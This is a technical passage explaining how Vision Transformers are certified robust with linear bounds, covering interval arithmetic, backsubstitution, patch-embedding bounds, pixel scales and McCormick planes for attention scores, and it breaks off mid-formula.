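# Certifying Vision Transformers with linear bounds: patch embedding, self-attention and softmax

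## The certification task and how linear bounds work

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network makes the same prediction for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, the set usually contains every image that can be made from a single photograph by changing each pixel slightly. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too faint for a person to notice that still change the network's prediction. Attackers find them by search, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, since a better search might succeed. Checking every image is also infeasible. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so even two allowed values per pixel give $2^{784}$ images.

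One way around this is to bound every quantity inside the network above and below by linear functions of the pixels, and to carry these bounds through to the output. The technique was developed in 2018 and 2019 for fairly simple networks. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, then extended it to the Transformer, an architecture first built for text. A Vision Transformer has nearly the same architecture but takes pieces of an image instead of words. Progress since then has been slower than the architecture's popularity might suggest, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still place the field "at a very early stage".

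### The property to prove

Write $x_0$ for the original image, laid out as a list of pixel values, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any one of them. The allowed images form the set

$$\mathcal{B} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

an L-infinity box. Each pixel value may go up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. So the changes in question are faint ones to all pixels at once, not adversarial stickers, which alter one small region of the picture as violently as the attacker pleases.

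The network turns an image into one score per class. If $f_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$ and $c$ is the correct class, then the margin over the rival $i$ is $f_c(x) - f_i(x)$, and the prediction stays at $c$ for as long as every margin is positive. The task is to show that

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \big( f_c(x) - f_i(x) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i \neq c.$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) define a robust network this way, apart from differences in notation, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Checking the definition takes nine minimisations per image with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's thousand classes.

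Finding the exact minimum is impractical for all but small networks. The problem is NP-complete even when the network's only nonlinear operation is ReLU, $\max(0, y)$. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact verifier Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Linear-bound methods instead compute a number that is provably no greater than the true minimum. If that number is positive, the minimum is too, which completes the proof.

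A bound is sound if no input in the set violates it, however loose it is. If the true minimum of some margin is 0.3, lower bounds of 0.2 and −0.1 are both sound, but only the positive one certifies the prediction against that rival. Verifiers of this kind are therefore incomplete, meaning that they may fail to certify a network that is robust. Liu and colleagues call this a "false alarm". The failure looks the same as when some allowed image does change the prediction, so a failed certificate does not show that the network is fragile. Proving fragility requires an image in the box with a different prediction.

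Soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Singh and colleagues designed their method, DeepPoly, to remain sound under floating-point rounding, and they criticize two earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, because they do not.

### A Vision Transformer, step by step

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the text Transformer as little as they could. This section uses their smallest model, ViT-Base, as its example, with 16×16-pixel patches and 224×224-pixel colour images.

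The network cuts the image into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches and flattens each one into a vector of 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned matrix maps each vector to a token, a vector of length $D$, which is also 768 in this model. The network then puts a class token, a learned vector that does not depend on the image, in front of the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. It also adds a learned position embedding to every token, which marks the token's place in the sequence.

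These vectors go through 12 layers, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Both parts begin with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the coordinates of a single token to mean zero and variance one and then applies a learned scale and offset. In the attention part, learned matrices next turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. One such set of matrices makes up a head. ViT-Base runs 12 heads side by side, with vectors of length $D_h = 64$. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, a head computes the attention score

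$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}},$$

and softmax then converts the scores of token $i$ into attention weights,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_t e^{s_{it}}},$$

which are positive and sum to 1 over $j$. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of values $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The network joins the outputs of the 12 heads end to end, multiplies by one more matrix, and adds the result to the token as it stood before the normalisation. This last addition is the residual connection.

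The feed-forward part works on every token separately. It normalises the token, maps it linearly to 3072 numbers, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to each, maps the outcome back to 768 numbers and adds it to the token through a second residual connection. If $z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after layer $\ell$, one layer amounts to

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

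After the last layer, the network normalises the class token and applies a final linear map to get the class scores. The other 196 tokens affect these scores only through the information that attention has already passed from them to the class token.

Many of these operations are easy for the verifier to handle. The patch embedding, the query, key and value matrices and the residual additions are all linear, and a linear function of a linear function is again linear. The difficulty comes from the many nonlinear operations, which are the normalisations, the scores, the softmax, the weighted sums and the GELUs. A single head has $197^2 = 38{,}809$ scores, so the 144 heads of ViT-Base have about 5.6 million, and each score is a sum of 64 products. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of ViT-Base directly from BERT, a text Transformer that Shi and colleagues left out of their experiments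 because they judged it too hard to bound tightly. The Transformers in Shi and colleagues' main experiments had at most three layers.

### Intervals and what they lose

The crudest way to bound a quantity is with an interval, which is a pair of constants that the quantity lies between. Interval arithmetic bounds a sum by adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together, and multiplying by a negative number swaps the two ends. One pass from the pixels to the class scores gives a sound bound and takes roughly as much computation as running the network a couple of times. But an interval doesn't record how its quantity depends on anything else, which loosens the bounds more than one might expect.

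A small example shows this. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let $w = u - x$. The interval for $u$ is $[0, 1]$, so interval arithmetic puts $w$ in $[0 - 1,\ 1 + 1] = [-1, 2]$. The true range is $[0, 1]$, because $w$ is 0 when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when $x$ is negative. The computed interval is therefore three times too wide after only one ReLU and one subtraction. For $w$ to reach $-1$, we would need $u = 0$ and $x = 1$ together, and for it to reach 2, we would need $u = 1$ and $x = -1$, but no value of $x$ gives either pair.

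Transformers are full of places where this can happen, since every residual connection adds a token to a function of the same token.

### Two lines in place of two numbers

A linear bound records how a quantity depends on earlier quantities, which an interval does not. It consists of two linear functions of those earlier quantities, one that stays below the bounded quantity and one that stays above it. Linear operations need no approximation, but a nonlinear operation needs a relaxation, which is a pair of linear functions that contain it over the range its input can take.

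Take ReLU with an input $y$ known to lie in $[l, h]$. If $h \le 0$ the output is 0, and if $l \ge 0$ the output is $y$ itself, so in both cases the bound is exact. The remaining case is $l < 0 < h$, where the graph has its kink inside the interval. There the relaxation is

$$s\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(y - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph and lies above the graph between them because the function is convex. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $s$ between 0 and 1 keeps it under the graph. Zhang et al. and Singh et al. both choose the slope that minimizes the area between the lines, which is $s = 1$ when $h > |l|$ and $s = 0$ when $h < |l|$.

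Keeping both lower lines, $0$ and $y$, would give a tighter, triangular enclosure. But later steps substitute these bounds into sums, and if $p$ terms of a sum each have two lower lines to choose from, the sum has $2^p$ possible lower bounds. Singh and colleagues therefore allow exactly one lower and one upper line per quantity.

In the earlier example, $l = -1$ and $h = 1$, so the upper line is $u \le (x+1)/2$. Substituting this into $w = u - x$ gives $w \le (1 - x)/2$, which is at most 1. A lower slope of 1 gives $u \ge x$, so $w \ge 0$ and the bounds on $w$ are $[0, 1]$, which is exact. A lower slope of 0 gives $u \ge 0$, so $w \ge -x$, which can be as low as $-1$, and the bounds are $[-1, 1]$. Both results are sound and tighter than the interval bounds of $[-1, 2]$.

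The best slope depends on what the network does with $u$ afterwards. For example, the true minimum of $u + x$ over the same range is −1. Slope 0 gives the lower bound $x$, whose minimum is also −1, while slope 1 gives $2x$, whose minimum is −2. The area rule doesn't account for this because it is based on the ReLU alone, and in this example the two areas are equal anyway. Later methods treat the slope as a parameter to optimise.

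Smooth activation functions need different lines. For tanh and the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords, and their framework accepts any function that can be bounded above and below by lines over an interval.

### Backsubstitution

In a deep network the linear bounds form a chain, each in terms of the layer before. Backsubstitution unrolls the chain from the output end. Suppose a margin equals $\sum_j c_j y_j + d$, where the $y_j$ are the quantities in the last hidden layer, and each of them has linear bounds $L_j \le y_j \le U_j$ in terms of the layer below. Then

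$$\sum_j c_j y_j + d \;\;\ge\; \sum_{j:\,c_j \ge 0} c_j L_j \;+ \sum_{j:\,c_j < 0} c_j U_j \;+\; d.$$

The sign rule for a lower bound is to use the lower function where the coefficient is positive and the upper function where it is negative, because $-3y$ is smallest when $y$ is largest. For an upper bound, the choices are reversed. The right-hand side is a linear function of the layer below, so one can collect terms and repeat the substitution until the bound depends only on the pixels.

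Collecting terms makes the method worthwhile because contributions from the same earlier quantity add up, and sometimes cancel, before any numerical bound is computed. Singh and colleagues show this on a toy network with two pixels, both in $[-1, 1]$, and two output scores. Bounded separately, the scores lie in $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$, which allows their difference to be as low as $1 - 2 = -1$, so there is no certificate. But the same hidden quantity appears in both scores with the same coefficient, so it cancels if backsubstitution starts from the difference itself. The bounds on the difference are then $[1, 4]$, which gives a certificate with the same network and relaxations. Verifiers therefore bound the margin as a single expression.

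At the end there is a linear function of the pixels, $a \cdot x + b$, that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the set. Its minimum over a norm ball has a closed form, which follows from Hölder's inequality and appears in the same shape from Zhang and colleagues through to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026):

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon} (a \cdot x + b) \;=\; a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \|a\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

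The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. For an L-infinity box, $q = 1$, so the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient gives the worst image, so this case hardly needs Hölder's inequality. For a maximum, the penalty is added instead of subtracted. In the small example, $x_0 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the maximum of the upper function $(1-x)/2$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, as before.

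The lines for a ReLU depend on $l$ and $h$, so the verifier needs an interval for the input of every nonlinear operation before it can bound the margin. Good intervals come from backsubstitution too, which adds computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) notes that backsubstitution starts from every layer, while backpropagation, the procedure for training networks, usually starts only from the last. The intermediate layers can also have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last. For a ReLU network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total time complexity as $O(m^2 n^3)$. A wide interval in an early layer also makes the lines there looser, which widens the intervals in later layers. Because $\varepsilon$ affects the lines as well as the final penalty, there is no simple formula for the largest radius that a method can certify,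 so one finds it by binary search.

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024), a paper on Vision Transformers that read text in images, states that Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN, is "algorithmically equivalent" to DeepPoly. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) likewise treats "CROWN/DeepPoly" as one relaxation, though the literature often presents them as rivals. The equivalence seems right except when $h = |l|$. The two candidate slopes then leave equal areas, and CROWN breaks the tie with slope 1 while DeepPoly breaks it with slope 0. The example above is such a tie, so CROWN as published would return $[0, 1]$ for $w$ and DeepPoly $[-1, 1]$. This is no reason to prefer either, because the outcome reverses for $u + x$.

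How much linear bounds gain over intervals on a real Transformer is something Shi and colleagues measured. They trained small text Transformers to classify Yelp reviews, allowed changes to the vector of one word in a sentence, and computed the largest radius at which each method could still certify the prediction. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that flips the prediction, and the distance to that word is a ceiling on any correct certificate. These are their average radii in the L-infinity norm:

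| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Each added layer shrinks the interval radius by a factor of several hundred or more, until it is useless in practice. The linear radius shrinks only by a factor of two or three per layer, and at three layers it is 3% of the ceiling. Not all of that gap is looseness, because actual words are sparse and a vector that matches no word might flip the prediction from much closer. However, the figures come from ten sentences per model, and the models used ReLU in the feed-forward part and layer normalisation without division by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues removed the division because doing so tightens the bounds.

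### What attention adds

In a simple feed-forward network, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one of its factors. The ReLU recipe relies on this, because a linear function of the pixels times a constant is still linear. An attention score, however, multiplies a query by a key, and both change with the image. If $q$ and $k$ were both equal to $x$, their product would be $x^2$, which backsubstitution of linear functions cannot handle without a relaxation for the product itself. The same problem returns after softmax, when the head multiplies attention weights by values.

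A ReLU has one input and one output, so two lines in the plane are enough to bound it. Softmax poses a different problem because each attention weight depends on the scores of all tokens through the denominator. Raising one patch's score lowers the weights on all the other patches, since the weights must sum to 1. Bounds that treat each weight separately lose this connection, much as the interval for $u$ lost its connection to $x$.

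Each output token of an attention layer also depends on every input token. In the feed-forward part, backsubstitution for a quantity in token 50 involves only token 50. Once it passes an attention layer, it involves coefficients for all 197 tokens and keeps them through the remaining layers. Shi and colleagues count on the order of $m^2 n^2$ coefficient matrices for pure backsubstitution through $m$ sub-layers and $n$ tokens. They reduce this number for text, where an attacker may change only one or two words, by writing the bounds as functions of those words alone. This doesn't help with an L-infinity box around an image, because all 196 patches can change at once.

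## Bounding patch embedding and positional encoding

A Vision Transformer first turns pixels into tokens. Each token coordinate is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so this stage is affine and linear bounds pass through it exactly. The bounds become loose only if the verifier then replaces each token with a list of intervals, even though each interval on its own is as tight as possible.

### Patch embedding as a convolution

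A convolution slides a small window of weights over an image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The stride is the distance between successive positions. If the stride equals the width of the window, the windows tile the image without overlapping, as patches do. Shao and colleagues therefore treat patch embedding as a convolution, a layer that verifiers could already handle.

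Suppose the image has $C$ colour channels, the patches are $P \times P$ pixels and the tokens have length $D$. Write $x_{c,i,j}$ for the pixel in channel $c$, row $i$ and column $j$, counting from zero. Coordinate $d$ of the token for the patch in row $r$ and column $s$ of the grid is then

$$z_{(r,s),d} = b_d + \sum_{c=0}^{C-1}\sum_{u=0}^{P-1}\sum_{v=0}^{P-1} K_{d,c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,Pr+u,\,Ps+v}.$$

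The patch embedding is a convolution with a $P \times P$ kernel, stride $P$, $C$ input channels and $D$ output channels. Its weights $K$ are the entries of the projection matrix that multiplies a flattened patch. That matrix has shape $P^2C \times D$, and each of its $D$ columns becomes one kernel of shape $C \times P \times P$, so the reshaped array has shape $D \times C \times P \times P$. If the network flattens patches with the colour channels last, one has to move the channel axis as well as reshape, or the verifier will certify a different network. Comparing the outputs of both versions on a few images catches this mistake.

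Backsubstitution through this layer needs no sign rule, because the lower and upper linear functions are the same. If a bound has coefficient $\lambda_{(r,s),d}$ on each token coordinate, the coefficient on a pixel is

$$a_{c,\,Pr+u,\,Ps+v} = \sum_{d} \lambda_{(r,s),d}\, K_{d,c,u,v}.$$

Only one token contributes to each pixel, since each pixel lies in only one patch.

The positional encoding doesn't depend on the image, so Shao and colleagues treat adding it as a linear layer with the identity matrix as its weight and the encoding as its bias. This addition shifts a token's range without changing its width.

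The class token is even simpler to bound because it enters the first layer as a constant, with zero coefficients on all pixels and an interval of width zero. Its query in that layer is also constant, so its attention scores are linear in the keys, with no product of two changing quantities. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that a fixed query makes the exact worst case of a single attention head computable in polynomial time. The class token's query is fixed only in the first layer, because attention there mixes information from the patches into the token.

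### What intervals lose

Take two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and a token with coordinates

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

Each coordinate ranges over $[-0.2, 0.2]$, and no narrower interval would be sound. If the next layer computes $z_1 + z_2$, the result in terms of the pixels is $2x_1$, which lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Adding the two intervals gives $[-0.4, 0.4]$, twice as wide. To reach 0.4, both coordinates would have to be 0.2 at once, which requires $x_1 = 0.2$, outside the allowed range.

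The tokens that the pixels can produce form the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 0.2$. The two intervals describe the square around it, which has twice the area.

The same comparison works for a whole patch. Let $W$ be the projection matrix and let the next linear operation compute $g \cdot z$ for some weights $g$. Around the value for the original image, the exact range extends in each direction by

$$\varepsilon \sum_p \Big| \sum_d W_{pd}\, g_d \Big|,$$

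where $p$ runs over the pixel values in the patch. With token intervals it extends by

$$\varepsilon \sum_p \sum_d |W_{pd}\, g_d|.$$

The exact formula, like backsubstitution, lets each pixel's contributions cancel, but the interval formula prevents this. If the entries of $W$ were independent normal draws with mean zero and those of $g$ were equal in size, the interval formula's range would be about $\sqrt{D}$ times as wide as the exact one, or 28 times for $D = 768$. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to how much precision the interval formula can lose.

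The gap between patch and token dimensions is even larger in the Vision Transformer that Shao and colleagues certify. It divides a greyscale image of 20 × 100 pixels into 80 patches of 5 × 5 and maps the 25 pixels of each patch to 128 coordinates. The tokens that a patch can produce therefore lie in an affine subspace of at most 25 dimensions, while a box of token intervals generally extends in all 128. Almost every point in the box is therefore a token that no image could produce.

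A verifier needs intervals to choose linear bounds for later nonlinear operations, but it can compute them and still keep the linear functions of the pixels. Discarding those functions and starting again from the intervals loosens the bounds. If the verifier keeps the functions, its bounds can stay exact well past the embedding. The layer normalisation that Shao and colleagues describe, like that of Shi and colleagues, omits the division by the standard deviation, so it is linear too. In such a network, the first layer's queries, keys and values are affine functions of the pixels, and the first relaxation comes at the attention scores. With standard layer normalisation, it comes earlier because the division is nonlinear.

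This distinction matters in the first layer, where Liu and colleagues describe finding the range of a query coordinate by applying the query matrix to the interval of each input coordinate. For an L-infinity ball around a word vector this is exact, because the coordinates vary independently. Their experiments, however, use L1 balls, in which the absolute changes to all coordinates sum to at most $\varepsilon$. A weighted sum with weights $w$ can then move by at most $\varepsilon \max_i |w_i|$, whereas separate intervals allow $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 512 weights of equal size, the interval bound is 512 times too wide. Their code builds on that of Shi and colleagues, whose formula uses the correct dual norm, so the experiments may well avoid the extra width that the written description implies.

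### When tokens share pixels

With an L-infinity box and patches that don't overlap, the tokens vary independently before the first attention layer, although the coordinates within each token depend on each other. An L2 ball around the whole image would make the tokens depend on each other too, because a large change to one patch would leave less of the perturbation budget for the others.

Some Vision Transformers use overlapping patches. If a window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring windows share a pixel, so changing it changes both tokens. The patch embedding is still a single affine convolution, so linear bounds in terms of pixels remain exact. A verifier that treats the tokens as independent would lose the dependence between neighbouring tokens as well as the dependence within each token.

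Other designs replace the single projection with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolutions that usually has activation functions in between. These activations make the stem non-affine, so a verifier has to relax them to bound the initial tokens. Any looseness in those bounds carries over into the bounds on every attention score.

### What epsilon measures

The radius $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. Image files usually store each value as an integer from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides by 255 to get values in $[0, 1]$, then subtracts a mean $\mu_c$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each colour channel. These steps are affine, so one can merge them into the convolution by dividing the weights for channel $c$ by $\sigma_c$ and adjusting the bias. The verifier then works directly on the $[0, 1]$ scale.

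If the verifier works on the normalised pixels instead, a change of $\varepsilon$ on the $[0, 1]$ scale becomes $\varepsilon / \sigma_c$. With a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, the normalised values run from −1 to 1, and a reported radius of 0.01 on that scale allows a change of about 1.3 grey levels out of 255, compared with about 2.6 on the $[0, 1]$ scale. When the channels have different standard deviations, a single radius on the normalised scale allows different changes to red, green and blue.

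Shao and colleagues certify radii from 0.001 to 0.01 without stating the pixel scale. On the $[0, 1]$ scale, one grey level is about 0.0039, so a certificate of radius 0.001 or 0.003 around an ordinary 8-bit image would cover no other 8-bit image. Their case is less clear-cut because they first rescale every image to 20 × 100 pixels, and changing one pixel of the original file can shift a rescaled pixel by a fraction of a grey level.

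The permitted range of pixel values also matters. Shao and colleagues define the input set by a separate interval $[l_i, h_i]$ for every pixel, which makes it possible to exclude impossible values. On the $[0, 1]$ scale one would set $l_i = \max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ and $h_i = \min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. A black pixel can then only get brighter, which halves its interval. For a linear bound $a \cdot x + b$, the minimum over such a set is

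$$b + \sum_i a_i \frac{l_i + h_i}{2} - \sum_i |a_i| \frac{h_i - l_i}{2}.$$

This is still sound for every valid image, and for a digit on a black background it should be noticeably tighter.

### Patches and words

Text has no equivalent of a pixel, so the set of allowed inputs to a text Transformer is usually defined around the vectors it looks up for each word. Shi and colleagues put a ball around one or two of these vectors and hold the other words fixed, and Liu and colleagues still perturb a single word in 2026. By contrast, a box around an image lets every patch change at once.

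In Shi and colleagues' experiments with L2 balls, the average radius they could certify for two perturbed words was between 47% and 60% of the radius for one, across two datasets and models of one to three layers. Sentences were limited to 32 words for single changes and 16 for pairs, so part of the difference may come from length. Still, the comparison suggests that a radius certified for one word at a time should not be assumed to hold when several words are perturbed together.

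The other common approach for text is to list the replacements for each word, such as synonyms. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) tabulates nine earlier deterministic methods, of which five change words or characters and four use balls. The two that verify Transformers both use balls. A list has the advantage that each item is a real word, but linear bounds need a continuous set, so a verifier typically encloses the listed vectors in a box, which brings back the problem of the diamond in the square. For vectors that represent whole sentences, Casadio and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the points, just as a square turned by 45 degrees would fit the diamond exactly. They tested this on small feed-forward networks rather than on Transformers.

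Ataei shows that, for one attention head, a verifier can find the worst case over listed substitutions exactly, so it doesn't need the enclosure. The verifier considers one candidate for the query word at a time. The head's output in a chosen direction is a weighted average of numbers $h_j$ with weights proportional to $e^{s_j}$. This average can reach a level $t$ only if some choice of words makes $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - t)$ at least zero. Each word affects only its own term of the sum, so the verifier can pick the replacement that maximizes each term separately instead of trying every combination.

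A certificate for a ball around a word vector covers substitutions by synonyms whose vectors lie within the certified radius, but gives no information about other synonyms, however natural they may be. Liu and colleagues include this limit when they write that a certified radius relieves concern about synonym attacks "within this region". They also mention attacks that split a sentence into tokens differently. When the new split changes the number of tokens, no ball around the original vectors contains the result.

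Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a certified region correspond to valid sentences, and shrinking the region makes it easier to certify but less likely to contain any sentence other than the original. A region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. In one example, a language model was asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it returned a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If both sentences are in the same certified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the second one the wrong label.

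Pixel boxes have less of this problem. Casadio and colleagues state that every point in image space corresponds to a valid image, which is true apart from rounding to whole grey levels, and a small enough change is invisible to a person. This advantage disappears if one uses a verifier built for text and puts a ball around each patch token. A ball large enough to contain every token that the pixel box can produce will generally contain many that it can't, and the certificate has to hold for those too. Bounds for images should therefore start at the pixels.

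## Bounding the attention scores

An attention score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, with 64 products in ViT-Base. Both factors of each product change with the image, so a verifier has to enclose the product between two planes. Optimisation researchers have known of suitable planes since the 1970s, and recent research on this step is mostly about how to choose among them.

### Four planes around a product

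Take a single product $qk$, with $q$ in $[l_q, h_q]$ and $k$ in $[l_k, h_k]$. The pair $(q, k)$ then lies in a rectangle. Neither $q - l_q$ nor $k - l_k$ can be negative, so

$$(q - l_q)(k - l_k) = qk - l_k q - l_q k + l_q l_k \ge 0.$$

Leaving $qk$ alone on one side gives a plane that lies below it everywhere in the rectangle, which completes the proof for $L_1$ in the list below. The other three planes follow in the same way from $(h_q - q)(h_k - k)$, $(q - l_q)(h_k - k)$ and $(h_q - q)(k - l_k)$, none of which can be negative either:

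$$\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k, & L_2 &= h_k q + h_q k - h_q h_k,\\
U_1 &= h_k q + l_q k - l_q h_k, & U_2 &= l_k q + h_q k - h_q l_k.
\end{aligned}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are lower bounds on $qk$, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are upper bounds. They are called the McCormick planes, after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976.

The proof also gives the gap between $qk$ and each plane. For $L_1$, the gap is exactly $(q - l_q)(k - l_k)$, which is zero along the two edges where $q$ or $k$ has its smallest value and largest at the corner where both have their largest values.

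For example, let $q$ range over $[1, 3]$ and $k$ over $[-1, 1]$. The lower planes are $L_1 = -q + k + 1$ and $L_2 = q + 3k - 3$. At the corner $(q, k) = (1, -1)$, where the product is $-1$, $L_1$ is exact and $L_2$ gives $-5$. At $(3, 1)$, where the product is $3$, $L_2$ is exact and $L_1$ gives $-1$.

If one factor is constant, as with the class token's query in the first layer, the rectangle reduces to a line segment and the gap is zero.

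### From products to a score

A lower bound on the score needs one lower plane for each of the 64 products. If the plane for the product of the query coordinate $q_{im}$ and the key coordinate $k_{jm}$ is $a_m q_{im} + b_m k_{jm} + d_m$, then

$$s_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_h}} \sum_m \big( a_m q_{im} + b_m k_{jm} + d_m \big).$$

Backsubstitution then turns the right-hand side into a linear function of the pixels, in which contributions from the query and key coordinates can cancel.

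The alternative is to multiply intervals. Over the rectangle, $qk$ ranges from the smallest of the four corner products to the largest, and adding up 64 such intervals gives an interval for the score. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper about the softmax step, describes this as a simple fallback for its image models and notes that McCormick planes can replace it.

To compare the two, suppose that a single pixel $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ determines both factors of the example, with $q = 2 + x$ and $k = x$. The product $x^2 + 2x$ has a true minimum of $-1$. Interval multiplication gives $-3$ because it allows $q = 3$ and $k = -1$ at the same time, which no value of $x$ produces. Substituting into $L_1$ gives $-(2 + x) + x + 1 = -1$, which is exact. But $L_2$ becomes $4x - 1$, whose minimum of $-5$ is worse than the interval result. Since all of these bounds are sound, a verifier that needs an interval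 for the score can compute several and keep the tightest.

### The least mean gap

Shi and colleagues use $L_1$ and $U_1$ for every product. They define the best plane as the one with the smallest average gap over the rectangle, weighting every pair $(q, k)$ equally, and prove that $L_1$ and $U_1$ minimize this gap.

Their proof goes through the places where a plane could touch the surface, but there is a shorter one. Write $m_q$ and $m_k$ for the midpoints of the two intervals and $r_q$ and $r_k$ for their half-widths. The average of a linear function over a rectangle is its value at the centre, which is also the average of its values at two opposite corners. Take the corners $(l_q, h_k)$ and $(h_q, l_k)$. A lower plane cannot exceed the product at either of them, so its average is at most

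$$\frac{l_q h_k + h_q l_k}{2} = m_q m_k - r_q r_k.$$

The average of the product is $m_q m_k$, so every lower plane has a mean gap of at least $r_q r_k$. A plane reaches this minimum if it touches the surface at both corners, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ both do. The same argument applies to the upper planes, using the other two corners.

In the example, both half-widths are 1, so the mean gap is 1. If all 64 coordinates of a head had these intervals, the gaps would add to 64, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ would leave a mean gap of 8 in the scaled score. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns a gap of 8 into a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. A useful certificate therefore needs much narrower intervals. With half-widths of 0.1, the mean gap in the score would be only 0.08.

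The gap is a product of two widths. In the first layer of a network whose layer normalisation omits the division, both half-widths are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving the radius divides the gap by four. By the previous section's estimate for random weights, separate token intervals make a linear quantity $\sqrt{D}$ times too wide. If that happened to both the queries and the keys, the mean gap would be $D = 768$ times larger than necessary.

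Shi and colleagues noticed that the other pair of planes has the same mean gap and adopted the first. This choice is arbitrary, but it can affect the result. Suppose someone changes the learned matrices so that one query coordinate and the matching key coordinate both reverse sign. The two minus signs cancel, so every score and prediction stays the same. But the lower ends of the two coordinates' intervals become upper ends, so the rule now selects what used to be $L_2$ and $U_2$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different certified radii.

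### Why the least mean gap need not give the best certificate

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue against minimising the average in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. A certificate has to hold at the image where the true margin is smallest, so a bound that is tight on average but loose at that image is of little use. Nobody knows which image that is, and finding it would amount to solving the whole verification problem.

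The average also includes pairs that never occur. In the one-pixel example, $q$ and $k$ rise and fall together, so the real pairs all lie on one diagonal of the rectangle. The rest of the network also matters, because a residual connection lets the same pixel affect the margin by a second route. The table below gives results for the product alone and for a network that also subtracts a multiple of $x$. The last column uses the average of the two lower planes, $2k - 1$.

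| Quantity to bound | True minimum | Using $L_1$ | Using $L_2$ | Using their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $qk$ | −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| $qk - 2x$ | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| $qk - 4x$ | −1 | −5 | −1 | −3 |

All three planes have a mean gap of 1, but each is the best in one row. The middle row also shows that the argument about the worst image is incomplete. The true minimum there is at $x = 0$, where all three bounds equal $-1$. The bounds from $L_1$ and $L_2$ are worse only because each slopes down to $-3$ at one end of the interval. A good plane must therefore be high enough at the worst image and have a slope that suits the rest of the expression.

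A verifier can deal with this by adjusting the plane to tighten the final bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does so in an appendix. It notes that the planes of Shi and colleagues are optimal for the single product but not necessarily for the network, and it interpolates between the two best planes with parameters that an optimiser can tune. Two papers from 2026 develop the same idea for Transformers.

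### Interpolated planes and tangent planes

Huang and colleagues propose two families of adjustable planes. One consists of the weighted averages

$$(1 - \alpha) L_1 + \alpha L_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

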